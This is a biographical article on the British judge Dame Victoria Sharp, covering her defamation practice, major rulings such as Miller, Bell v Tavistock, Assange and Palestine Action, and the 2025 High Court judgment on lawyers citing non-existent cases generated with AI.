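# Dame Victoria Sharp: barrister, judge and President of the King's Bench Division

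## Barrister, High Court judge and appeal judge, 1979 to 2019

Dame Victoria Sharp (born 8 February 1956) is a retired British judge. From June 2019 until autumn 2026 she was President of the King's Bench Division, the largest of the three divisions of the High Court of England and Wales, and the first woman in the post. The division was called the Queen's Bench Division until Charles III became king in September 2022. Her career matters to the regulation of lawyers because the High Court can call to account any lawyer who misleads it. She used that power in June 2025 in a judgment on citations of cases that do not exist, which lawyers had produced, or probably produced, with AI. By then she had been a barrister for thirty years and a judge for sixteen, and had worked for much of that time on the law governing what people may publish about one another.

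### At the Bar

The legal profession in England and Wales has two main branches. Solicitors deal with clients, gather the evidence and run the case. Barristers, known together as the Bar, argue in court and write specialist advice, usually getting their work from solicitors one set of instructions (a "brief") at a time. The Bar Standards Board now regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors. Both investigate misconduct and can take serious cases to a disciplinary tribunal, which can end a lawyer's career. When Sharp started out, and until the mid-2000s, the professions' own representative bodies, the Bar Council and the Law Society, regulated them.

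Sharp began a law degree at Bristol in 1975. In *Rt Hon. Lady Justice Sharp, DBE*, the address that accompanied her honorary doctorate from Bristol, Clarke (2014) recalled that as a student she chaired debates, argued mock appeals, and fainted at the first real trial she watched, a murder case. To become a barrister, a student must be "called" to the Bar by one of the four Inns of Court, which are societies in London. Sharp told Clarke that she chose the Inner Temple mainly because it had the biggest car park. The Inn called her to the Bar in 1979.

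A new barrister then trains as a "pupil" under an experienced one and hopes for a permanent place in chambers, where self-employed barristers share premises and clerks. Sharp had wanted to practise labour law but, on Clarke's account, got a pupillage almost by accident at 1 Brick Court, a small chambers specialising in defamation, which she joined in 1982. Her pupil master, Richard Rampton, smoked French cigarettes at his desk. According to the Law Society Gazette, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, said at her swearing-in as President that she had once packed the ends of Rampton's cigarettes with gunpowder from a firework, and that one blew up in his face during a client meeting.

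Defamation is the publication of a statement that seriously damages someone's reputation in the eyes of ordinary people; libel is defamation in lasting form, such as print. Sharp's best-known case as a junior was Lord Aldington's libel action against the historian Nikolai Tolstoy, who had accused him of committing war crimes in May 1945. The case was tried before a judge and jury in 1989. Garnier (2019), a friend from the same chambers who represented Tolstoy's co-defendant, recalled in the speech *Dame Victoria Sharp DBE, President of the Queen's Bench Division* that Rampton and Sharp appeared for Tolstoy. They lost, and the jury awarded Aldington £1.5 million, then a record. Most of Sharp's clients were newspapers defending such claims. Garnier said that some of them were barely interested in the facts and tended to find it inconvenient that what interests the public differs from what is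 in the public interest.

The Bar of the 1980s made few allowances for a barrister with children. Sharp married a junior doctor and had four children in five years. She took no maternity leave because barristers, being self-employed, are not paid while they are away, and solicitors with an urgent case will find someone else. She told Clarke that if you were absent from chambers "you did not receive briefs and you had no job". She went into labour during one hearing and, Garnier added, finished her submissions first. These stories come from speeches in her honour, but they fit what other women remember. In First 100 Years' *Late developer*, a barrister who was looking for pupillage in the late 1980s recalled a letter from her law school that called her pregnancy her "illness/disability". She counted only a handful of chambers that offered women a real chance.

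In 1998 Sharp became a recorder, a part-time judge who sits for a few weeks a year, mostly on criminal trials in the Crown Court, while continuing to practise. This is how barristers usually try out judging and how the authorities assess them. She took silk in 2001, meaning that the Crown appointed her Queen's Counsel (now King's Counsel), a rank for senior barristers, who take the heaviest cases and normally lead a junior. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division* gives the 2001 date, but the Inner Temple's directory entry, *The Rt Hon Dame Victoria Sharp DBE*, gives 1986, which is hard to reconcile with her work as Rampton's junior three years later.

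As a Queen's Counsel, she was lead counsel for Associated Newspapers when Rupert Lowe, the chairman of Southampton Football Club, sued over an article by a former politician. In 2008 she won *Curistan v Times Newspapers* for the *Sunday Times*. The paper had reported, partly in its own words, what a Northern Irish MP had said in Parliament about alleged IRA money-laundering by a Belfast businessman. The dispute was about qualified privilege, which protects a fair and accurate report of parliamentary proceedings even if the allegation it repeats is untrue.

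### The High Court and *DFT v TFD*

Sharp became a deputy High Court judge, another part-time post, in 2008. She became a full-time High Court judge on 13 January 2009, according to *Dame Victoria Sharp sworn in as a Lady Justice of Appeal* from 5RB, a rival media law chambers. The High Court hears the more serious civil claims and challenges to the decisions of public bodies. Its Family Division deals with children and divorce, its Chancery Division with business, property and trusts, and its King's Bench Division with nearly everything else. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *President of the King's Bench Division to retire from the judiciary* (2026), the King's Bench Division has over 70 judges and includes specialist courts and lists such as the Administrative Court, the Commercial Court and the Media and Communications List. Its judges also travel the country to try the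 most serious crimes. A High Court judge normally sits alone, but two or more sit together as a Divisional Court for weightier public law, criminal and professional conduct cases.

Sharp told Clarke that she could be working from seven in the morning until nine at night. Her work was broad, but libel and privacy cases naturally came her way. In one, a tennis player sued over an article headlined "The world's worst tennis player". Clarke explained that he lost because the article set out his 54 defeats in a row, and readers who knew of them would have reached the same conclusion themselves.

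In *DFT v TFD*, in September 2010, she considered the harder question of how much secrecy a court should give a victim of blackmail. She sat alone and wrote the judgment during a public row about "super-injunctions", orders that forbid publishing certain information and also forbid reporting that the order exists.

In *DFT v TFD* (Sharp, 2010), a man told the court that a woman with whom he had had a sexual relationship was threatening to expose it unless he paid her very large sums. On 9 September his lawyers applied for an injunction without telling her or the press. Sharp thought the evidence cogent. She banned publication for seven days, concealed the parties' names, restricted access to the court file and prohibited any report of the proceedings. She imposed this last ban because, if the woman learned of the application before she was served with the order, she could avoid service or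 try to defeat the order before it bound her.

A judge in that position has heard only one side and depends on that side's lawyers for the facts and the law. English law therefore requires them to disclose the points against their own client.

When the case came back a week later, the woman had received the order. She denied the blackmail but agreed that the injunction should continue. Her consent did not settle the matter, because section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 stops a court from restraining publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to win at trial, which normally means more likely than not. So Sharp went through the two-stage test for privacy claims:

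1. Did the man have a reasonable expectation of privacy? She held that he did. The information was about sex in his own home, few people knew it, and he held no public office.
2. If so, did his right to private life outweigh the other side's right to free expression? Again she held that it did, since publication would carry out a blackmail threat, and a blackmailer's right to free expression is "extremely weak", if it comes into play at all. Nor was there any public interest in disclosure. It was not enough, she wrote, for information to be interesting to the public. Her old newspaper clients would have known the line.

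The remaining issue was the terms of the order. The man's barrister, Hugh Tomlinson QC, wanted both the anonymity and the reporting ban to last until trial. He argued that if newspapers could report that an injunction existed, each would add a different detail about the man until readers could combine them to identify him ("jigsaw identification"). He had evidence that this had happened in earlier cases.

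Sharp accepted the evidence but lifted the reporting ban. She tested each restriction on the assumption that the others stayed in force. With the names hidden, the file restricted and a new clause specifying what could be published, which in the end was only what was in her judgment, she considered the risk of jigsaw identification minimal. Someone might still leak the man's name anonymously, but that could happen under any order, since the people bound by it have to know whom it protects, so it did not justify this ban. She kept his anonymity because his name would have led the press to the information the order protected, and because the public has a strong interest in encouraging blackmail victims not to pay.

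I think the reasoning holds up, but nobody in court was pushing hard against it.

The woman consented to the injunction, and the only response from the press was a letter from Gill Phillips, the *Guardian*'s head of editorial legal services. Phillips raised general points about open justice and wrote that this did not look like a case the paper wanted to join. 5RB made a similar observation in its note on *AMM v HXW*, another alleged blackmail case from the same months, writing that neither defendant claimed to be entitled to disclose the information.

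Sharp applied the summary of the law in *DFT v TFD* that November in the High Court case *KJH v HGF* (2010), where a blackmailer had threatened to reveal stolen private information. A 2015 Family Division judgment, which vLex lists among the cases citing *DFT v TFD*, refers to the passages on the first, short-lived reporting ban as an example of an "anti-tipping-off order". On this view, an order's existence could be kept secret for as long as it took to serve the order.

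### The Court of Appeal and *Stocker v Stocker*

From 2012 to 2013 Sharp was a Presiding Judge of the Western Circuit, one of the six court regions of England and Wales. Presiding Judges are High Court judges who oversee the courts in a region and decide which judges try its most serious criminal cases. The job took her back to the Bristol court where she had fainted as a student.

In 2013, after little more than four years as a High Court judge, Sharp became a Lady Justice of Appeal, a judge of the Court of Appeal. The court's judges usually sit in threes and hear appeals from the High Court, the Crown Court and the county courts. Only the Supreme Court is above it, and that court takes few cases, so the Court of Appeal's decision is final for most litigants. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New President of the Queen's Bench Division, Dame Victoria Sharp* calls her promotion the quickest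 ever to the Court of Appeal.

By then she was an authority on how courts decide what allegedly defamatory words mean. In *Rufus v Elliott* (2015) she added a qualification to the standard guidance. Trial judges quoted it, including Mr Justice Mitting in a case that went badly for her.

In December 2012, in a Facebook exchange with the new partner of her former husband, Ronald Stocker, Nicola Stocker wrote that he had tried to strangle her. She also mentioned threats, "gun issues" and a suspected breach of a court order to leave her alone. He sued for libel, saying the strangling comment meant he had tried to kill her. She said it meant he had gripped her neck violently enough to make her fear for her life. The difference mattered because truth is a defence to libel and there was evidence for her version. Police officers had seen red marks on her neck about two hours after the incident, in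 2003.

Mitting consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which gave two senses of "strangle": to kill by squeezing the throat, or to constrict the throat painfully. He reasoned that because her husband had succeeded in constricting her throat, "tried to" could not go with the second sense and had to mean that he had tried to kill her. She lost the case because her husband had not tried to kill her.

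She appealed, and lost again on 12 February 2018. 5RB's *Stocker v Stocker* lists the judges as Lord Justice McFarlane, Lady Justice Sharp and Sir John Laws, and the New Law Journal's *Ex-wife loses appeal over defamatory Facebook comments* (2018) confirms that Sharp gave the main judgment. Sharp held that dictionaries have no part in deciding what words mean in a libel case, because the test is the impression the words make on an ordinary reader. But she thought Mitting's use of a dictionary had done no harm, because he had used it only as a check and his reasoning did not depend on it.

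Mrs Stocker also relied on section 5 of the Defamation Act 1952, which allows a defendant who has made several allegations to succeed without proving every one, if the unproved ones do no material further damage to the claimant's reputation. Sharp answered that an attempt to kill is far more serious than the common assault Mitting had found proved. Her answer is clearly right if the words did allege attempted killing.

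On 3 April 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. In *Stocker v Stocker*, Lord Kerr (2019) agreed with Sharp that a statement's meaning depends on how an ordinary reader would understand it, but disagreed with her about how Mitting had used the dictionary definitions. The judge had raised them on the first day of the trial, before any evidence or argument about meaning, and had never described them as a check. Kerr thought it plain that Mitting had treated the two definitions as the only possible meanings, or at least as his starting point.

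Kerr also pointed out that the result was odd. Had Mrs Stocker written "he strangled me", Mitting would have taken her to mean a painful grip, because she had survived. Because she wrote that he *tried* to, which most people would regard as the milder accusation, Mitting took her to mean an attempted killing. The word "try" also doesn't always imply failure, since someone who says "I tried to regain my breath" may have regained it.

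The change in meaning altered the outcome. Lewis Silkin's *Bad break up or divorce* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, records that the court found Mrs Stocker's statement true on its proper meaning, because her husband had grasped her by the throat, so she could rely on section 5. The note also mentions warnings, when the case first drew attention in 2016, that abusers were using libel law to silence their accusers.

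So Sharp's application of the law was overturned, though her statement of it was upheld. She had read the trial judge's reasoning generously, as appeal judges often do, but the record of what he had said in court did not support that reading.

The reversal did not visibly harm her career. On 5 April 2019, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Prime Minister's office announced that she would succeed Sir Brian Leveson as President of the Division. She had been his deputy, as Vice-President, since January 2016. That post involved helping to manage the Division's judges and, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, sitting on the Judicial Executive Board, through which the most senior judges help the Lord Chief Justice run the judiciary, and on the Judges' Council, which represents judges of every rank.

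## President of the King's Bench Division from 2019: the office and its major cases

### The office

Sharp took over when Sir Brian Leveson retired in June 2019. Outside the law, Leveson was best known for his 2011 and 2012 inquiry into the conduct of the press, which Sharp had spent much of her time at the Bar defending. At her swearing-in on 25 June, Christina Blacklaws, then president of the Law Society, said she hoped women in the profession would soon have no firsts left to achieve, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary.

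The President is one of the Heads of Division, a small group of judges who rank just below the Lord Chief Justice. The King appoints the President, but a panel of five chooses the candidate, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *President of the King's Bench Division*. The Lord Chief Justice chairs the panel and nominates a second member. The other three are the chair of the Judicial Appointments Commission (the independent body that selects judges), a lay member of the commission, and someone the commission's chair nominates with the Lord Chief Justice's agreement. The panel must also consult the outgoing President if practical.

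The panel reports to the Lord Chancellor, the cabinet minister responsible for the courts, who can accept its choice, reject it or ask the panel to reconsider, but cannot name someone else. The Lord Chief Justice has much more influence than ministers, with two of the panel's five places and a veto over one other. Candidates must be qualified to sit in the Court of Appeal, and nearly all already do. The panel that chose Sharp's successor in 2026 included a Supreme Court judge, Lord Sales, according to Global Legal Post's *Sir Colin Birss named Master of the Rolls*.

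The President's main administrative task is deciding where the Division's judges, 71 at full strength, will work. Some sit in the Administrative Court, which reviews the decisions of ministers and public bodies, and some in the Planning Court, which handles disputes over development. The Commercial Court hears large business disputes, many of them between foreign companies that have chosen English law for their contracts. The Technology and Construction Court hears disputes over building, engineering and IT projects. The President can also issue guidance on how these courts run. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *President of the King's Bench Division* lists a June 2025 practice note for the Commercial Court, which Sharp issued with the judges in charge of that court.

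She also oversaw the judges who were away from London trying serious crime. These duties did not let her tell a judge how to decide a case. A President can correct another judge's decision only by hearing an appeal against it, and the other judges hearing it may outvote her.

The President is automatically a judge of the Court of Appeal, so Sharp could hear criminal appeals as well as preside over Divisional Courts. Her major cases as President came from both kinds of court.

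### Running the courts

In February 2020 Sharp also became Deputy Head of Criminal Justice, assisting the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the criminal courts. The pandemic reached those courts a month later. When she announced her retirement in January 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary credited her with helping to steer them through it. It said England and Wales was one of the only jurisdictions in the world where the criminal courts had "continued to sit". The Law Society Gazette repeated the claim, attributing it to the judiciary.

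The courts kept dealing with urgent work during the pandemic, much of it by video, but so did courts in many other countries. No new jury trial began in England and Wales between 23 March and 18 May 2020. Restarting after eight weeks was quick by international standards, and it meant finding courtrooms where twelve jurors could sit two metres apart. Even so, the number of cases waiting in the Crown Court rose from around 40,000 when the pandemic began to around 60,000 by the middle of 2021, according to Ministry of Justice figures. By late 2025 it was close to 80,000.

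It would be unfair to blame Sharp for those numbers. The backlog was already growing in 2019, when the government was funding fewer sitting days, and a strike by criminal barristers in 2022 made it worse. Ministers decide how many courtrooms and sitting days to fund, and judges decide how to use them. The figures therefore cannot show how much worse things would have been under someone else.

The judiciary also credits her with leading the introduction of livestreaming in the Court of Appeal and broadcasting from the Crown Court, though she was one of many people behind these changes. The Court of Appeal began streaming civil hearings in November 2018, when she was still Vice-President. Television cameras first filmed a Crown Court judge passing sentence in July 2022, at the Old Bailey. Broadcasters had campaigned for this for years, and Parliament had to approve an exception to a 1925 ban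 on photography in court. The broadcasts show only the judge explaining the sentence.

In a heavy case the King's Counsel usually does all the talking, and a junior who has done much of the preparation may not speak at all. This makes it hard for juniors to become good advocates, a problem Sharp knew from her own years as a junior. In a smaller reform, the judiciary announced in November 2023 that judges would ask, in suitable cases, whether the parties had considered giving junior counsel a speaking part. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Dame Victoria Sharp* lists the initiative. The judge only asks, so a client who is paying for a King's Counsel can still insist on hearing one.

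The *Daily Telegraph* reported in June 2023 that Sharp and Dame Sue Carr, another Court of Appeal judge, were the final two candidates for Lord Chief Justice. The selection process is confidential, so the report is unconfirmed. Carr was appointed, becoming the first woman to hold the office, and took the title Lady Chief Justice. Three years later, she led the court that reversed Sharp's last major public law decision.

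### Prorogation and puberty blockers

Sharp had been President for less than three months when the most politically charged case of her career began. On 28 August 2019 the Queen, on the advice of the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, ordered Parliament to be prorogued for about five weeks, until 14 October. During a prorogation neither House can meet, debate or pass laws. The United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and many MPs wanted to use the weeks before then to stop it leaving without an agreement. Gina Miller, a businesswoman who had already won a constitutional case over Brexit, asked the High Court to declare Johnson's advice unlawful.

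Sharp heard the claim in an unusually senior Divisional Court, with the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, and the Master of the Rolls, Sir Terence Etherton, who headed the civil side of the Court of Appeal. In a joint judgment they dismissed the claim as not justiciable, meaning that a court could not decide it. They reasoned that a Prime Minister might want a prorogation for many political reasons, and that the law supplied no standard for judging those reasons or how long a prorogation should last. Scotland's highest civil court published the opposite conclusion on the same day, 11 September.

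Miller's case skipped the Court of Appeal and went to the Supreme Court, where eleven justices ruled unanimously in her favour on 24 September. They agreed that courts should not second-guess political judgments, but said that the case was about the limits of a legal power, which courts have always decided. They also supplied the standard that Sharp and her colleagues had thought was missing, ruling that a prorogation is unlawful if it has the effect of stopping Parliament from doing its constitutional job without a reasonable justification. The government had offered no good reason for shutting Parliament for five weeks at such a time, so the prorogation was void, and MPs returned the next day.

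The Supreme Court's decision is the law, though some still defend the Divisional Court's view. The legal philosopher John Finnis, for example, argued that the justices had invented their standard and taken over a question that belonged to Parliament and the voters. The Divisional Court's decision was at least an orthodox reading of earlier cases, in which no court had set aside a prorogation.

The judges in *Miller* had been cautious about their role, but the Court of Appeal thought that Sharp's court was not cautious enough in her next major case, *Bell v Tavistock* (2020). The case was about puberty blockers, drugs that pause the physical changes of adolescence. The Tavistock and Portman NHS Trust ran England's only specialist service for children distressed about their gender, and referred some of them for this treatment. One claimant, Keira Bell, had started blockers at 16, then taken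 testosterone and had a double mastectomy at 20, and had come to regret it. The other was the mother of an autistic 15-year-old on the waiting list.

The claimants argued that children could not give valid consent to puberty blockers. Under *Gillick*, a House of Lords decision of 1985, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if he or she understands enough about what it involves. The dispute was over what the child had to understand. The Tavistock treated blockers as a separate stage, which gave a child time to think. Sharp, Lord Justice Lewis and Mrs Justice Lieven cited evidence that nearly every child who took blockers later took cross-sex hormones. They held that a child therefore had to understand the likely effects of the whole course of treatment, including the possible loss of fertility and the effect on adult sexual relationships. They thought it highly unlikely that a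 child of 13 or under could do this, and doubtful at 14 or 15. They suggested that doctors might want a court's approval even for patients of 16 and 17, whom the law presumes able to consent.

The NHS almost immediately stopped new referrals for under-16s unless there was a court order. In September 2021 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Burnett again presided, this time with Sir Geoffrey Vos and Lady Justice King. They said the Divisional Court should have dismissed the claim because it had not found the Tavistock's policy unlawful. Instead it had made general findings about what children of different ages could understand, based on disputed medical evidence untested by cross-examination. *Gillick* left that judgment to the doctor treating the particular child. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

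Later events partly support the Divisional Court's unease about the treatment. The paediatrician Hilary Cass, who reviewed gender services for NHS England, reported in April 2024 that the evidence for puberty blockers was weak. In December 2024 ministers indefinitely banned new prescriptions of them for gender dysphoria in under-18s, outside research. But the Court of Appeal's objection was about who should decide and by what procedure. It thought the question better suited to processes of this kind, a medical review and a decision by ministers, than to a two-day hearing before three judges.

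### *Foster* and *Assange*

In *R v Foster* (2023), Sharp sat as an appeal judge in a criminal case, and her court corrected the lower court's decision. Carla Foster had taken abortion pills at home in May 2020, when she was between 32 and 34 weeks pregnant. The general legal limit is 24 weeks, and the limit for pills taken at home is 10. Because of the lockdown, women could get the pills by post after a telephone consultation, and Foster's answers to the provider had suggested she was about seven weeks pregnant. She pleaded guilty under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In June 2023 Mr Justice Pepperall sentenced her to 28 months, half of it to be served in prison.

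Five weeks later Sharp, Lord Justice Holroyde and Mrs Justice Lambert reduced the sentence to 14 months and suspended it, so Foster went home that day. The appeal was only about the sentence, since she had admitted the offence. The mitigation was very strong: she had gone to the police with the truth, was deeply remorseful, and had three children who depended on her, one of them with special needs. Sharp said the case called for "compassion, not punishment", and that keeping Foster in prison would achieve nothing useful.

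Nobody appealed further. The judgment did not change the offence itself, which only Parliament could repeal. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 379 to 137 to end the prosecution of women for ending their own pregnancies.

In February 2024, Sharp heard another case involving free speech. The United States wanted to try Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, on 18 charges, mostly for obtaining and publishing secret military and diplomatic documents. The Home Secretary had ordered his extradition, and a High Court judge had refused him permission to appeal. Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson heard his last attempt to get that permission. They had to decide only whether he had an argument with a real prospect of success, not whether he should be extradited.

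On 26 March they rejected six of Assange's nine grounds and found the other three arguable. Two of these concerned whether he could rely at trial on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Assange is Australian, and an American prosecutor had said that the government might argue that foreigners could not rely on it in a case about national defence information. English law forbids extradition if a defendant might be prejudiced at trial because of nationality. If Assange could not rely on the First Amendment, extradition might also breach his right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The third ground was that he might face the death penalty. None of the existing charges carried it, but nothing prevented the United States from adding one that did.

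The judges gave the US government three weeks to offer assurances on these points. It promised not to seek the death penalty, and Assange's lawyers accepted that. On free speech, it promised only that he could "seek to rely" on the First Amendment, and said that the American courts would decide whether it applied. The original problem remained, since he could ask for the protection but would not necessarily get it. On 20 May Sharp and Johnson gave him permission to appeal on the two connected grounds.

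No court heard the appeal, so it remains undecided whether English law would have allowed the extradition. In June Assange agreed to plead guilty to a single charge in return for a sentence equal to the time he had already spent in a British prison, and flew home to Australia. Sharp's ruling may well have improved his bargaining position, but neither side has said how much it mattered.

### The ban on Palestine Action

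Sharp's last major public law case concerned the ban on Palestine Action, and was still before the courts when she retired. Palestine Action is a protest group that broke into and damaged the premises of companies it linked to the Israeli military. In June 2025, days after activists got into an air force base and sprayed paint on two aircraft, the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that she would proscribe the group as a terrorist organisation. The ban, which took effect on 5 July, made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it, and the police began arresting people for holding up placards.

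The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori) (Appellant) v Secretary of State* (2026) divides the legal issue into two parts. First, the Terrorism Act 2000 lets a Home Secretary proscribe a group only if she believes it is "concerned in terrorism", which the Act defines to include serious damage to property as well as violence against people. Second, if a group meets that test, the Home Secretary can still choose whether to proscribe it, and she must make that choice in line with her own published policy and with the rights to free expression and free assembly in articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

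Huda Ammori, one of the group's two founders, challenged the ban. Mr Justice Chamberlain had given her permission to bring the claim, and observers expected him to hear it. Sharp, Mr Justice Swift and Mrs Justice Steyn replaced him shortly before the hearing in November 2025.

On 13 February 2026 the judges held that the ban was unlawful because Cooper's reasoning had been inconsistent with her policy and because the ban interfered with articles 10 and 11 more than the circumstances justified. They did not accept that the group was peaceful, finding that it promoted its cause through crime and that a few of its actions amounted to terrorism. But those actions were not yet on a scale that warranted criminalising all its supporters, when the ordinary criminal law could deal with people who broke in and damaged property. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

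The contrast with *Miller* is smaller than it looks. In 2019 Sharp and her colleagues thought there was no legal standard to apply to the Prime Minister's decision. Here Parliament had provided one, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to ask whether an interference with Convention rights is proportionate. The difficulty was in applying that test to a minister's judgment about national security, and the Court of Appeal disagreed with her completely on this.

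Five judges, led by Baroness Carr, upheld the ban on 15 June 2026. They held that Cooper had applied her policy correctly and that the ban "struck a fair balance" between national security and the rights of protesters. According to The UK News' *Britain court upholds ban on Palestine Action as terrorist group*, Carr wrote that the group "openly promotes unlawful violence that amounts to terrorism". So the two courts agreed that some of what Palestine Action did was terrorism, but differed over how much terrorism there had to be, or how openly the group had to encourage it, for a ban to be proportionate.

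Ammori applied to the Supreme Court, which on 29 July allowed her to appeal on articles 10 and 11 but refused to consider the policy. The argument about the policy was one of the two reasons Sharp's court gave, and it has now failed permanently.

Lord Reed and four other justices heard the appeal on 4 and 5 November, with the final afternoon closed to the public. Raza Husain KC, for Ammori, argued that only three of 385 actions over five years had been assessed as meeting the definition of terrorism, The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported. Sir James Eadie KC replied for the Home Office that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. Jewish organisations intervened on both sides. The Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council said activists had attacked Jewish charities and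 businesses, while a group called the Jewish Bloc said this confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism.

By then the police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban, and they arrested another 27 outside the court on the first day of the hearing. The justices reserved their decision and had not given it by early December 2026.

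## Supervising lawyers: the Hamid jurisdiction and the 2025 judgment on false citations

As President, Sharp also had to decide what to do about lawyers who misled the High Court or abused its procedures. The court's power to deal with such lawyers is known as the Hamid jurisdiction, after a 2012 immigration case. The power predates the case, since the court has always been able to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to it.

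### How the jurisdiction works

In *Hamid*, Sir John Thomas, then the President, was annoyed by last-minute applications to stop people's removal from the country. Many had no merit, and solicitors often filed them the evening before a morning flight that the client had known about for days. According to *Last minute judicial reviews*, by the immigration barrister Colin Yeo, Thomas threatened to make solicitors who did not explain the urgency on the court's form appear in open court with their senior partner, and to publish the firm's name. If they persisted, the court would refer them to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The solicitor in *Hamid* had apologised and stayed anonymous.

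The jurisdiction now covers every kind of case. A judge who notices a problem refers the papers to the "Hamid judge", a High Court judge responsible for these matters. The Hamid judge normally sends the lawyer a "show cause" letter asking for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the case can go to a Divisional Court.

The two AI cases of 2025 moved faster than that. Sharp's order of 12 May, the High Court's *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* (2025), records each step. Mrs Justice Dias and Mr Justice Ritchie had each referred a case on 9 May. Mr Justice Linden, the Hamid judge, passed both to Sharp on 12 May, and the same day she listed them before a Divisional Court for 23 May. She told the lawyers that the court would consider proceedings for contempt, meaning deliberate interference with the administration of justice, and suggested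 that they take legal advice. (The order named the wrong London borough. The defendant was Haringey.)

### Earlier conduct cases

Sharp had exercised the Hamid jurisdiction before she became President. In the High Court case *Sathivel, Ajani and Ncube v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), she and Mr Justice Green sent the files of three immigration cases to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

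Her first big Hamid case as President, the High Court's *DVP & Ors v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), ended more gently. Solicitors for six asylum seekers had asked for an urgent ruling, within 72 hours, about conditions for people housed in a former military camp in Pembrokeshire. All six had already left the camp, five of them four weeks earlier, but the form did not mention this. In the box for the reasons for urgency, the solicitors referred the judge to another document, which gave none. They also sought orders about more than a hundred other residents who had never instructed them. Sharp and Mrs Justice Tipples called this a significant abuse and carefully considered a referral, but decided that a public judgment was enough because the lawyers had apologised and the firm had introduced new training.

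Sharp heard *In re a barrister* (2023) alone in the High Court. The barrister had forwarded a judgment to the chambers' marketing team without opening the attachment, which included confidential annexes that could have put the claimants at risk. The team published the whole attachment on the chambers' website. The barrister told the court and planned to tell the Bar Standards Board (BSB). Sharp found that the breach was careless rather than intentional and took no further action.

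In the High Court's *Qazim Tota v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), she and Linden dealt with three referrals:

- A paralegal, who assists lawyers but is not qualified as one, had described herself as a solicitor on court forms. The judges referred the matter to the SRA, partly because her supervisor had been slow to see how serious it was.
- A paralegal at another firm had made an application without the knowledge of the firm's director. The judges thought the hearing and the judgment had dealt with it sufficiently.
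- A tax barrister had asked for urgent orders without disclosing that a judge had rejected much the same arguments a month earlier, in a case that he himself had argued. He offered no apology and did not come to the hearing. The judges referred him to the BSB.

So before 2025 a lawyer who owned up and apologised had a fair chance of leaving with nothing worse than a critical judgment.

### The two cases of 2025

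Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson heard the AI cases together in the High Court on 23 May 2025 and gave judgment on 6 June in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*.

Mr Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him and instructed a pupil barrister, who drafted the grounds of his claim. She wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says only that the council "may" do so. She also cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates.

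The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and wrote again two weeks later. The barrister drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain it, which the law centre's solicitor approved after having "I" changed to "we". The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The barrister told Ritchie that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from a list of cases she kept. He did not believe her, because a non-existent case could not have got onto the list through research. He ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, but said he could not determine whether she had used AI.

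Sharp and Johnson did not decide the point either. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research. In a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. She also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a county court matter. The judges noticed that the grounds used the American spelling "emphasized", which she did not use in her letters.

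*Al-Haroun* was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Dias became suspicious of the authorities in the claimant's letters and witness statements, and a judicial assistant checked 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one supposedly decided by Dias herself. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or had nothing to do with the application.

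In this case, nobody disputed that AI had been used. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The solicitor's own barrister conceded that this "could not be worse". Sharp and Johnson found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research.

### The duty to check

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns learned from a vast quantity of text. The High Court noted in a footnote that false information from such a system results from how it works. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they follow a standard form, with two names, a year, a court and a number. A system that has learned this form can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist.

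The judges accepted that AI is useful in litigation, for example in sorting large numbers of documents, but said freely available tools were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". A lawyer who uses AI for research must therefore check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or addressing a court. Such sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on research that someone else did with AI.

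Lawyers can check citations for free in the National Archives' database, and a search for *El Gendi* would have taken a minute. The judges also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer when it was unsure. They thought this would make no material difference and that checking was what mattered.

They then set out what a court can do when a lawyer has not checked:

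| Response | When it is appropriate |
| --- | --- |
| Public criticism | Not enough alone, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
| Striking out the case | Depends on the facts; a judge had just done this to a former solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
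| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer may have known the material was false, or had no honest belief that it was true; up to two years in prison |
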